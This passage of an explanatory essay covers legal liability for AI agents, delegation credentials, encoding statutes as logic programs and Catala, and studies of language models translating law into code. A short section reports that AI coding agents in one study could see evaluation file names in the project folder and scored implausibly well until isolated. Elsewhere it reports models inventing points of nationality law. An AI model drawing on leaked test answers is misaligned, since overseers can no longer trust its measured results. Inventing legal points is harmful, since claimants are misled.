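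In June 2026 the court went further and held that under California law Workday can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, even if the employer is not, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments that it is a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

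By the same logic, a company that supplies an AI agent to a tenant might itself be the tenant's agent and owe the tenant a duty of loyalty. Unlike its software, the company can consent to that role. This is speculative, because *Mobley* concerns discrimination statutes and companies can disclaim such duties in their terms of service.

Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that it could face large and unpredictable claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users, and that liability and contractual protections are uncertain, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Because that warning is about Anthropic's own exposure, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a better guide to whether users must honour the contracts their agents make.

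### Credentials and payment mandates

A tenant usually gives the agent an instruction such as "stay under 1,000" in a chat that the landlord never sees. A delegation credential puts the instruction into a form that others can check. The tenant's phone holds a secret key and uses it to sign a short electronic record naming the agent, the acts the agent may perform, the maximum rent and an expiry date. The landlord's software checks the signature against the tenant's public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered any part of the record. The software then compares the rent with the limit and looks up whether the tenant has since revoked the credential.

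A payment mandate does the same for spending. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, a user who is present for the purchase signs the exact items and price. A user who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, and the agent may buy within its conditions, such as a price ceiling.

A spending cap limits payments but does not stop an agent from making promises. Signing a lease may cost nothing on the day, so an agent whose card has a limit of 1,000 can still commit the tenant to twelve payments of 1,100, even though the card will decline the first one.

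A credential also affects what the landlord can reasonably believe about the agent's authority. A landlord who has seen the limit cannot claim to have thought the agent could exceed it, while a valid credential with no limit is good evidence of apparent authority. Showing the limit protects the tenant but weakens their bargaining position, since a landlord who can read "maximum 999" has little reason to offer 900. One solution would be for the tenant's system to answer only yes or no to whether a rent is within the limit, and only once, after the two sides have settled on that rent.

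Current protocols can show that someone technically authorised an agent but, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, not whether the grant of legal authority was valid. A thief with the tenant's unlocked phone might produce the same signature as the tenant. The limit on an agent's authority may also be unclear. For example, "Maximum rent 999" does not settle whether the agent may accept a rent of 950 with a compulsory service charge of 150.

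### The lease at 1,100

Suppose the tenant's agent signs a lease at a plain rent of 1,100 a month, 100 above the tenant's limit. A human agent would have had no actual authority to do this. The tenant would still owe the rent if the landlord had good reason to believe the agent had authority, for instance because the tenant had written "my agent will settle the terms" without mentioning a limit. The tenant could then recover the extra 100 a month from the agent. If the landlord knew the limit, or relied only on the agent's own claim to have authority, the lease would not bind the tenant unless the tenant ratified it.

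If the agent is an AI, a court in a state that has adopted UETA would most likely treat the signature as the tenant's own act. The agent's authority would then be irrelevant, and so would the tenant's private instruction to it. The lease would bind the tenant at 1,100, even if the tenant never read it. A court that relied on apparent authority instead would probably reach the same result, since the tenant gave the agent the means to sign in the tenant's name.

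The tenant's best argument is mistake, which requires that the landlord knew, or had good reason to know, that the tenant did not mean to agree to this rent. A credential showing the limit would be strong evidence, as would a message from the agent that its client could not go above 1,000. A rent of 1,100 is too believable to be evidence by itself, though 11,000 for the same flat should have made the landlord suspicious. American courts would also ask whether the mistake mattered enough to the deal, and a tenth of the rent is a borderline case. A tenant who discovers the error and moves in anyway will probably lose the right to object.

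If the landlord also used an AI agent, that agent might have received notice of the tenant's limit and ignored it. A human letting agent's knowledge would normally count as the landlord's. Under *Quoine*, a court would look instead at what the programmer knew, but the programmer may have finished work months earlier and never heard of this tenant. Courts would do better to treat landlords as knowing what their systems received, since otherwise landlords could avoid knowing about tenants' limits by automating their side of the deal.

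The tenant may therefore be worse off than with a human agent. On a one-year lease, a human agent who exceeded the limit would owe the tenant 1,200. The software cannot owe anything, so the tenant would have to claim against the company that supplied it. Desai and Riedl expect that company's terms of service to disclaim perfect operation.

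## Writing legal rules in a form a machine can execute

The housing agency's agent can work from the text of the grant scheme, as a language model does, or from a program that sets out how the rules fit together. Such a program can list the rules behind each answer, but someone has to write it, and every way of writing it keeps some features of the law and loses others.

### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

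In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, spent two months translating about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without a lawyer's help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe the result. They used Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Section 1(1) of the Act gives citizenship to anyone born in the UK after the Act took effect if a parent is a citizen or settled there. In shortened form, the rule looks like this:

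```
x becomes a citizen on date y under section 1(1)
   if x was born in the UK on date y
   and the Act was in force on date y
   and on date y a parent of x was a citizen or settled in the UK
```

Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. To show that Peter is a citizen, the program needs his date and place of birth and a qualifying parent, and it gets each of these from another rule, from stored data or from the user. A user who is prompted for the name of Peter's father can type "why" to see the rule that requires it.

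For exceptions, the team used "negation as failure", which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. If the program cannot show that an exception covers someone, it assumes that none does. This is sensible when the program has all the relevant rules and facts, but it gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. The Act presumes that a baby found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies, so it treats the contrary as shown and denies the baby citizenship, when the Act was meant to grant it. The team fixed this by letting the program conclude that neither parent qualifies only after someone had identified both.

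The exercise also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the reason for the child's citizenship no longer applies, but the Act has no provision for withdrawing it.

The team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500 rules, and ran about 150 of them on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. They repeatedly had to rewrite earlier rules when they reached later sections of the Act. For example, a child born outside marriage could become legitimate when the parents married, so "is a parent of" had to become "is a parent of on a given date" in every rule that used it. Robert Kowalski, one of the team, later helped to develop Logical English. *Logical English for Law* (Kowalski, Dávila and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a restricted form of English that software translates into Prolog. It makes the rules easier for lawyers to read, but somebody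 still has to work out the logic.

### Duties and what follows a breach

The nationality program mostly works out whether a person has a certain status. A rule that tenants must report a pay rise is different, because it still holds when a tenant ignores it. Deontic logic represents such rules with three operators. O(p) means p is obligatory, P(p) means it is permitted, and F(p) means it is forbidden. In the standard system, forbidding an act is the same as making its omission obligatory, and an act is permitted if it is not forbidden. The system also assumes that duties never conflict, so O(p) and O(not p) cannot both hold.

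This assumption causes trouble when someone breaks a rule and a second duty takes effect. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example adapted from earlier work by Prakken and Sergot:

1. A cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog.
2. If it has a dog, it must have a fence and a warning sign.
3. It has a dog.

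Line 1 implies that the cottage must not have a fence, while lines 2 and 3 together imply that it must have one. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including duties unrelated to these rules. A lawyer would see no difficulty, because the owner has broken the first rule and now has to make the dog less dangerous.

Second duties of this kind, such as paying compensation or a late fee, are common in law. One way to represent them is the compensation operator, written ⊗, which *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) uses. In the housing scheme, "report the pay rise ⊗ repay the excess" would mean that the tenant must report the pay rise and, if they fail to, must repay the excess. The duty to repay takes effect only once the tenant has broken the duty to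 report, so the two never conflict. Encoding the cottage rules also requires a way to give the duty to build a fence priority over the ban on fences.

Wiles explains a more basic objection to treating norms as statements. A command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false, so a logic should not give it a truth value. Wiles instead uses input/output logic, which pairs conditions with consequences and does not treat the norm itself as true or false. His implementation does not yet handle duties that arise from a breach.

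### The housing grant in defeasible logic

A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. In the version that Cristani and colleagues use, a program contains facts, strict rules that have no exceptions, defeasible rules, and "defeaters", which can block an opposing rule but cannot establish a conclusion themselves. A separate list records which rule prevails when two conflict. Leaving the hardship waiver aside for now, the housing grant looks like this:

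```
Rule 1 (defeasible):  income under 2,000  =>  grant
Rule 2 (defeasible):  gave up income      =>  no grant
Rule 3 (defeater):    good reason         ~>  grant
Priorities:           rule 2 beats rule 1; rule 3 beats rule 2
```

To prove "grant", the program must find a strict or defeasible rule for the grant whose conditions hold. For every rule against the grant, it must also find either that the rule's conditions fail or that the conditions of a stronger rule for the grant hold.

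Consider three tenants, each with an income of 1,900:

- Ana has always earned 1,900. Rule 1 applies and rule 2 does not, because she gave nothing up. The program proves "grant".
- Ben cut his hours because he was bored. Rules 1 and 2 both apply, and rule 2 is stronger. Rule 3 could rescue the claim, but the official has found no good reason, so it does not apply. The program proves "no grant".
- Chloe cut her hours to nurse a parent, and the official accepts this as a good reason. All three rules apply. Rule 1 supports the grant, rule 2 opposes it, and rule 3 beats rule 2. The program proves "grant".

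If the programmer had written rule 3 as an ordinary defeasible rule instead of a defeater, it could establish the grant without rule 1. Dan, who earns 2,500 after leaving a better-paid job to nurse a parent, would then receive a grant meant for people earning less than 2,000. Ana, Ben and Chloe would get the same results as before, so testing the program on them would not reveal the mistake.

Ben would also lose if nobody had asked for his reasons, since rule 3 applies only when a good reason is on record. The encoding therefore puts the burden of proof on the tenant, even though the scheme doesn't say who bears it. With rule 3 written correctly, the program proves neither "grant" nor "no grant" for Dan, because no rule refuses people for earning too much. The agency needs another rule that refuses any application for which the program can't prove "grant".

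### Decision tables and Catala

A decision table lists combinations of conditions and gives an outcome for each. The same three rules fit in four rows:

| Income under 2,000? | Gave up income? | Good reason? | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | No |
| Yes | No | Either | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three yes-or-no conditions produce eight combinations. The four rows cover each combination exactly once, and an official can check this without knowing formal logic. The drawback is size, because ten conditions produce 1,024 combinations. The table also doesn't show which rows come from the general rule and which from an exception, so an amendment may mean reworking the whole table. Sergot and colleagues add that decision tables suit a fixed type of question, whereas logical rules can also help people explore what the law implies.

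*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language of the same name for tax and benefit law, where the rules come close to describing a calculation. One of its examples is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises that limit to $500,000 for certain married couples. Statutes usually give the general rule first and the special cases later, often in separate articles. *CUTECat* (2024), a paper on testing Catala programs, identifies this structure as a poor match for ordinary programming languages. In Catala, the programmer puts the code for each paragraph directly beneath the legal text and, where necessary, marks it as an exception to an earlier definition, so the exceptions stay visible.

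The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program uses it. If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided the rule's own condition holds. If two apply and neither has priority, it stops with an error, which Merigoux and colleagues take as a sign of a programming mistake or a serious flaw in the law. In the same situation, defeasible logic proves neither conclusion, without raising an error. The error is safer for a benefits agency because an official has to look into it, whereas a missing proof would become a refusal.

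Dan's case could go wrong in Catala too, because an exception can take effect even if the general rule's condition isn't met. A safer encoding first works out whether the tenant is "disqualified". Giving up income disqualifies a tenant, with an exception for those who had a good reason. The program then pays 300 if the income is under 2,000 and the tenant is not disqualified.

While writing the rules for French family benefits in Catala, the language's designers found a bug in the official software. Catala is good at calculating amounts and conditions, but it was not built to reason about duties and breaches. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes extending it with operators for obligation and time.

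### A new threshold from 1 July

Suppose the legislature lowers the threshold to 1,800 from 1 July, but a transitional clause lets anyone entitled to the grant on 30 June keep the 2,000 threshold until 31 December. A programmer who only replaced 2,000 with 1,800 would get June claims wrong if the agency decided them in July, and would leave out the transitional clause.

The threshold needs rules of its own:

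```
Before 1 July:        threshold is 2,000
From 1 July:          threshold is 1,800
Exception, until 31 December:
   if the tenant was entitled on 30 June, threshold is 2,000
```

Ana still earns 1,900 when she claims for August. To find out whether the exception covers her, the program has to run the whole scheme again for 30 June, using June's threshold and her June income. She was entitled then, so her August threshold is 2,000 and she gets the grant. Eve also earns 1,900, but she only became a tenant in July, so her threshold is 1,800 and the agency refuses her claim.

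Frank's case shows why facts, as well as rules, need dates. He earned 2,050 in June and 1,850 in August. If the program stored only his current income, it would test 1,850 against June's threshold, wrongly find that he was entitled on 30 June, and pay him for August. His June income was too high for him to be entitled then, so the 1,800 threshold applies to his August income and he gets nothing.

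Real statutes contain such tests. Some cases under section 121 depend on whether a couple met certain conditions immediately before one of them died, and parts of the nationality Act depend on a person's status immediately before the Act came into force. An agency should also record when it learned each fact. If in October Ana corrects her June income to 2,100, she loses the basis for her August grant, but an official reviewing the file should still be able to see why the agency paid her.

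Even adding months to a date can produce different answers. A six-month deadline that starts on 31 August would end on 31 February, which doesn't exist. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) reports that adding two years to 29 February 2004 gives 28 February 2006 with one widely used Java library and 1 March with a standard command-line tool. The law sometimes specifies which date applies. French civil procedure, for example, rounds down to the earlier one. The paper also reports several date ambiguities in a Catala version of France's housing benefits. A claimant could lose a benefit because a programmer didn't notice how a library rounds dates.

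### Marking up the documents

A program also has to find the version of the law that was in force on the relevant date. The Akoma Ntoso standard marks up the structure of legislation, judgments and parliamentary documents, so that software can recognise, say, section 3(2) and the amendment that changed it. LegalRuleML marks up the logical content of rules, including obligations and exceptions. Both standards help systems exchange legal texts and rules, but Wiles points out that neither defines which duties follow from a given set of facts. An agent would still need a reasoning program to decide Ana's claim. Cristani and colleagues wrote their rules directly in defeasible logic because they found LegalRuleML wordier and less transparent.

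### Inputs that someone has to decide

None of these programs can work out whether Chloe had a good reason, so they all take the answer as an input. Sergot and colleagues met the same problem with "good character" in the nationality Act and settled for qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". Perron and Logie (2024), in *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT*, recommend leaving words such as "reasonable" out of the encoded part of a rule, so that the program does not decide questions the law leaves open.

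The hardship waiver is discretionary, so the program needs two inputs: whether an official has found hardship, and whether the official has then decided to waive. If the programmer writes "hardship => grant", the program makes the waiver mandatory whenever hardship is found. Sergot and colleagues handled a similar power in the nationality Act by adding a rule that applies only if the minister decides that it should.

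Some missing inputs are harder to notice. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may assume that the ban does not apply to people who use wheelchairs, but the program will not account for that exception unless the coder writes it down.

A language model could supply the inputs and explain the result, leaving the reasoning in between to a logic program. Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, has tried this "AI sandwich" on section 1(1) of the nationality Act. According to *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), a report by Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, the models were very good at extracting facts from a user's story, and the logic program worked reliably when those facts were correct. But when the models explained the result, they often added invented points of nationality law that a user could not tell apart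 from the program's answer. Perron and Logie had better results with a similar combination, which gave plain-language answers as accurate as the logic program's. Both trials covered only a small piece of legislation, so they don't show how often such a system would mislead claimants. A safer design would show the logic program's own answer next to the model's explanation.

### Should the code be law?

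A government can write the code while it drafts the statute, have someone translate the finished statute, or enact the code itself.

Drafting rules and their code together is the original aim of "rules as code", a movement that began in New Zealand in 2018. The main advantage of drafting them together is that drafters can correct mistakes before they become law. In Jersey, a drafter can rewrite a provision as if-then statements and turn them into a clickable diagram. A policy official then marks each condition as met or not met and checks whether the legal effect follows. If the housing scheme's drafters had done this, they might have noticed that the scheme doesn't specify who must prove a good reason.

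However, this approach is slow because it covers only new legislation, and it takes staff time. Jersey's project had dedicated funding from 2023 to mid-2025 and now continues as part of the drafting office's ordinary work, with help from volunteers. *From Paris* (modparl) describes a narrower tool that lets French members of parliament simulate amendments to tax and benefit rules. They can see an amendment's effect on sample households and the national budget without waiting weeks for the government to reply.

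The large body of law already in force can only be translated into code after it has been written. France is trying this with Catala. By March 2026 its family benefits fund and its tax authority had each taken part in a proof of concept, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026). The tax authority, DGFiP, has a Catala project for income tax. The project's task list has separate labels for questions that need legal interpretation, interpretations the authority has approved, and work that has been through pair programming. This is a sensible way to keep programmers from settling legal questions alone.

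Perron and Logie, a government lawyer-developer and a legislative drafter writing in a personal capacity, translated a Canadian federal statute's definition of "navigable water" into code. They chose it because it looked simple, but it needed a good deal of interpretation, and they had to consider the English and French texts together because both are official. They regard such code as a supplement to the law, similar to guidance. The main weakness of encoding a statute after it is enacted is that its flaws are already law. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office warns that encoding always uncovers logical mistakes, which by then only a court or the legislature can correct. Encoding can also introduce new errors.

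Wiles argues that legislatures should enact code that AI systems can execute directly, instead of hoping that the systems interpret English correctly, so that there is no gap between the law and the program. Tax statutes already partly do this when they set out formulas. Wiles limits the proposal to law that can and should be formalised, and admits that full formality has a drawback. One of his examples turns a sentence about people without ties leaving a room into a formula so dense that "no lawyer will ever write it".

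Jersey's drafters do not expect legislatures to enact code, and think courts should continue to decide what legislation means. They would let the drafting office publish a basic encoding that adds nothing to the text, a government department publish a fuller one that reflects its own interpretation, and private firms build on both. Each layer would be more useful than the one before, but more likely to contain something a court would reject.

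The strongest argument against binding code is that any mistake in it becomes law. If the legislature had enacted the faulty version of rule 3, Dan would be legally entitled to his grant on an income of 2,500, and the agency could not correct the program without new legislation. For the housing grant, it would be better to draft the code and text together and let the text prevail if they conflict.

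Code without legal force can still determine what people receive, though, if the agency pays whatever its program calculates. *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits* describes how researchers without access to the official source code rebuilt the calculation and met the officials who write the housing rules. The researchers identified three types of small programming choices that had gone unnoticed. Few tenants could do the same, so an agency that runs such a program should publish the code and the interpretations behind it.

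## How accurately laws are translated into code

People who separately translate the same law into code often write different programs, even when the law is as simple as a speed limit. In an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, which the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes, 52 programmers each worked alone to write a program that counted speeding violations and issued mock tickets. All the programs used speed data that the researchers had recorded from one car on an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every speed reading above the limit.

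Part of the gap came from the question of how to count offences, which had never needed an answer in traffic law. A police officer with a speed gun usually catches a driver once, but a sensor takes readings continuously. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) gives the researchers' own account of the choice between treating each reading over the limit as a separate offence and treating an unbroken run of them as one. At one reading a second, five minutes of speeding would be 300 offences under the first method and one under the second.

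Experienced coders can translate the same law differently. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently turned the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into logical rules. They agreed on the meaning of about half the terms but only 3% of the rules. After they settled on a shared vocabulary and tried again, their agreement on the rules rose to between 26% and 53%.

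Mistranslations have also done harm outside experiments. *Code-ifying the Law*, by Escher, Bilik and colleagues, mentions legal software that ended children's healthcare and led to fraud charges against innocent people. The study examined how programmers encode law and concluded that the divide between computer science and law makes the work "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions" (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

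Encoding by hand is slow as well. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) gives the length of the French tax code as about 3,500 pages. At that rate, one person would need three or four years to encode it, and parliament would amend it many times before the work was finished. This slowness is the main reason for trying language models.

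### Dutch planning rules and US benefits

The Dutch government runs a website where people can check whether they need a permit, for example to put up a wind turbine. Experts wrote the programs behind it as linked decision tables. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to recreate 95 of these programs from the legal text. He ran four kinds of prompt five times each for every program, which produced 1,900 new programs.

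Graus then ran the generated and official programs on the same inputs. He could do this only where the prompt had listed the official program's inputs and outputs, and only for the 58 programs with few enough inputs to try every combination. Over 13,080 test cases, the generated programs gave the same answer as the official ones 51% to 53% of the time, averaged across programs.

That is a poor result, because the match on programs that answer yes or no was about 60%, and tossing a coin would get 50%. The model's task was also easier because someone had already worked out which facts matter. In the housing case, if the list of inputs left out hardship, the program would have no waiver, however well the model wrote the rest.

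The score may understate what is possible. Graus switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, although such reasoning usually helps with this kind of task. The test also gave very rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones. When Graus counted only the best of the five runs, a third of the programs matched the official one completely and half matched it at least 90% of the time. But choosing the best run requires the official answers, which an agency encoding a new law does not have.

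Between June 2024 and February 2025, researchers at Georgetown University tested several language models on the rules for food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in seven US states. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that the models did better with simple rules and detailed prompts, and needed outside knowledge and human oversight when the logic was complex. The models are now at least two generations old, so these findings are mostly of historical interest.

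### Similar code, different outcomes

Comparing outcomes takes work, so many studies instead measure how closely generated code resembles a reference, usually an expert's encoding of the same text. Graus measured both outcomes and resemblance and found that the two measures often gave conflicting results. One generated program about wind-turbine noise scored 0.85 out of 1 for structural similarity but gave the official answer in only 30% of cases. Another, about alarm installations, scored 0.37 but gave the official answer every time. It had two decision tables, while the official program had nine, but most of those nine passed a value along or checked that the user had answered.

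In the defeasible version of the housing grant example, the faulty rule 3 differs from the correct one by a single arrow, so the mistake would barely lower a similarity score. Yet the faulty rule gives Dan a grant on an income of 2,500.

For the Catala benchmark, Lorenzo and colleagues tested models on 89 provisions and scored the code for valid syntax and for resemblance to the published version. GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala 2% of the time with no examples and 89% with sixteen. The best open model, which they had trained further on Catala code, reached 93%. Neither score establishes that the code applies the law correctly. Valid syntax means only that a machine can read the program, and one output lost marks for resemblance because it said "up to 30 April" where the reference had "before 1 May", which means the same thing. Another left out an exception, which would matter a great deal to a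 claimant. Lorenzo and colleagues suggest using such code as a draft for the lawyer and programmer who write Catala together, and do not claim that it is usable as it stands.

Code can pass tests that do not check whether it applies the law correctly. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, translated data-breach laws from 13 US states into Python code that passed 89.4% of their tests. Each test checked whether the code had correctly recorded a feature of the text, such as a condition or a cross-reference. None checked whether the code could determine if a particular company had to report a particular breach.

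### When the reference is wrong

Horner and colleagues compared AI models' encodings of part of Australia's consumer code for telecoms companies with an expert's encoding. Their best setups, using OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, reproduced 36 of the expert's 52 rules. But some of the supposed errors were improvements. The code requires a company to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframes *or* asks for urgent treatment. The expert had encoded only the first condition. Some models added a rule for the second, which was scored as an error.

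The reference used to check translated code can also simplify the law on purpose. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) had models write code for US income tax and compared its results with those of TAXSIM, an established research calculator. The statute withdraws one tax exemption in steps as income rises, but TAXSIM withdraws it smoothly, so code that followed the statute differed from TAXSIM by $2 to $52 on the affected returns.

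### The price of a wrong tax return

A count of right answers does not show how much the wrong ones cost. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, put a price on them. They used 100 invented cases under nine sections of US tax law, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. An answer was right only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. Each return then had a cost, based on actual US penalties:

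```
Tax too high:                           the amount overpaid
Tax too low by more than both
  $5,000 and 10% of the tax due:        20% of the shortfall
Tax too low by less than that:          nothing
System declines to answer:              $270
```

The average American spends $270 on filing. The mean cost over all 100 cases is the lowest price a company could charge for the service if it paid for its own mistakes.

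The team tried three methods. In the first, the model worked out the tax itself. In the second, it wrote a Prolog program containing both the law and the facts. In the third, it translated only the facts, given a hand-coded version of the law and five similar cases as examples.

| Method | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the tax itself | GPT-5 | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
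| Writes law and facts as a program | o3 | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| Writes law and facts as a program | GPT-5 | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| Translates only the facts | GPT-4.1 | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| Translates only the facts | GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

The systems in the last two rows gave almost the same number of right answers, but GPT-4.1 costs about sixteen times as much as GPT-5. Subtracting $270 for each refusal leaves roughly $23,400 for GPT-4.1's eight errors and $230 for GPT-5's nine. With so few errors, one or two large ones can make up most of the estimate, and the margin of error on GPT-4.1's figure is larger than the figure itself.

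The $16 figure is also too low. The formula assigns no cost to a shortfall of $4,000, although the taxpayer still owes the money and probably interest. It also leaves out the cost of encoding the law by hand, which is small per return if millions of people use the system and large if few do. The models date from 2025, so their exact scores are out of date. The method of pricing errors is still useful, and a benefits agency could adapt it by counting what a wrongly refused tenant loses.

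Running a system twice and accepting only matching answers helped in some cases. It cut GPT-4.1's cost from $248 to $40 when the law was already written as code. It helped much less when o3 worked out the tax itself, and o3 gave the same wrong answer twice in 17 of the 100 cases. When a model has misunderstood a rule, agreement between two of its runs is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

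### Testing against real records

Bae's main test compared the output of encoded rules with 10,901 statements by listed South Korean companies about whether they were small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. The statements came from the companies' annual reports and covered the fiscal years 2015 to 2023.

New size limits took effect in January 2015, but a transitional clause let companies that qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. The clause is in the amending decree's closing provisions, outside the main text, where a programmer could easily miss it. Without the clause, Bae's hand-written program matched 83% to 86% of the statements for 2015 to 2017. Adding it, along with a rule that companies can use a later grace period only once, raised the match rate to 89% or 90%.

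The records also provided some evidence about a disputed sentence in the clause, which could mean that companies still over the limits in April 2018 lost their status at once or that they had three more years. Bae had encoded the first, stricter reading. The two readings gave different answers for 189 statements, and 130 of those matched the stricter one. No court or ministry has settled the question, and companies' views of their own status don't determine what the law means. The result also depended on corrections to the data, since the split had been nearly even until Bae fixed errors in how software had extracted the statements.

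In November 2026 Bae had four language models turn the same rules into code. Given the right provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced programs that agreed with Bae's own in 98.9% of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89.0%. Bae's program matched 89.1% of the statements, so the model did about as well as Bae. Testing the model only against Bae's program would have made it look nearly perfect. Much of the gap between the programs and the statements probably comes from missing facts, since about a third of a sample of disagreements pointed to ownership tests that Bae's program leaves out.

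Having the right legal text in the prompt mattered more for some models than for others. For companies covered by the transitional clause in 2015, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 matched 93.5% of the statements when the prompt included the clause and 34.8% when it included only the main provisions. Gemini often reached the right result without the clause by applying a different grace period. Bae therefore found no method of selecting provisions that was better across all four models in the planned comparison.

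Gemini's programs for US income tax produced results within 1% of TAXSIM's on nearly all of 2,000 invented returns, even when Bae gave it no legal text. The model had evidently learned the rules in training, so the result is little evidence of how well it would translate rules that no model has seen, such as those for a new housing grant. The Gemini models are the most recent in any of the studies, but more capable ones are available, so the best current performance is unknown.

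### Testing the housing grant's code

The housing agency could start by testing all eight combinations of the yes-or-no conditions, as Graus did. It would also need to test incomes of 1,999 and 2,000, and dates before and after each change in the law.

A second method is to write down statements that any correct program must satisfy, such as "without a waiver, nobody earning 2,000 or more receives the grant". Software can then search for a tenant whose result violates one of them, and would soon find Dan. Bae used such statements to find faults in generated code and sent the code back to the model for repair. One statement contained the disputed reading of the transitional clause, so the repair added that reading to the program. A lawyer should therefore check the statements as carefully as the code.

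Simulation can help check whether rules about conduct have been translated accurately into code. Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate Britain's rules for road junctions into Logical English, then ran the result in simulated traffic (*You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*). An agency could similarly test its coded rules on invented claimants, though someone would still have to decide what each claimant should receive.

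The agency should also keep the test answers away from any AI agent that writes the code. Bae had to discard a first round of tests because the agents were working inside the project folder, and the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, the model named the correct revenue limit every time, even without any legal text. After Bae isolated the model, it named the correct limit 60% of the time.

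Past housing decisions would be the most realistic test, but they repeat the agency's mistakes. If its online form had rejected every income of 2,000 or more, the records would contain no waivers, and a program that omitted the waiver would match them perfectly. The agency would need to have officials decide a sample of those claims again, from the tenants' own accounts, before using the records to test the program.

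## Applying vague words and discretion

Even when the housing grant's code has been thoroughly tested, the program still relies on an official or a language model to judge whether a tenant had a good reason for giving up income. Legal philosophers disagree about what a person does in making such a judgment, and how much of the work software could take over depends partly on which of them is right.

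### The vehicle in the park

In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He later said that legal words have an "open texture", meaning that it is unsettled whether they apply to some cases. He argued that this is partly because people who write rules cannot foresee every situation, so they have not decided what they want in the ones they missed. In his view, a judge who decides a case in the penumbra therefore has to make a choice that adds a little new law.

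Soni and Kennedy, in *Rules as Code and Large Language Models*, note that Hart tied open texture to natural languages, and suggest that encoding the law could resolve it. This seems too hopeful, because programmers foresee no more than drafters do. A programmer can replace "vehicle" with a list, but the program will then give a definite answer about mobility scooters even if no one considered them. *Closing the Loop* is more cautious and looks for law that can be formalised in areas such as deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules. But eligibility rules can also contain vague words, such as "without good reason" in the housing grant rule.

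The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same year that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but nobody can tell whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for. Fuller also imagined a ban on sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train, and another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the first has slept, but most people would still say the ban was meant for the second.

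If Hart is right, an agent could decide the core cases and pass the rest to a person. But Fuller argues that some cases that look clear are not, and an agent that sorts claims by their wording would fail to pass these on. For example, a tenant whose whole workplace voted for a pay cut to avoid redundancies has literally given up income, but it is not clear that a rule about giving up income should apply.

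Interpreting a word is different from exercising discretion, although Hart thought judges do some of both in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a word applies. Officials have to interpret "good reason", while the hardship waiver lets them make a choice, and different officials may lawfully choose differently.

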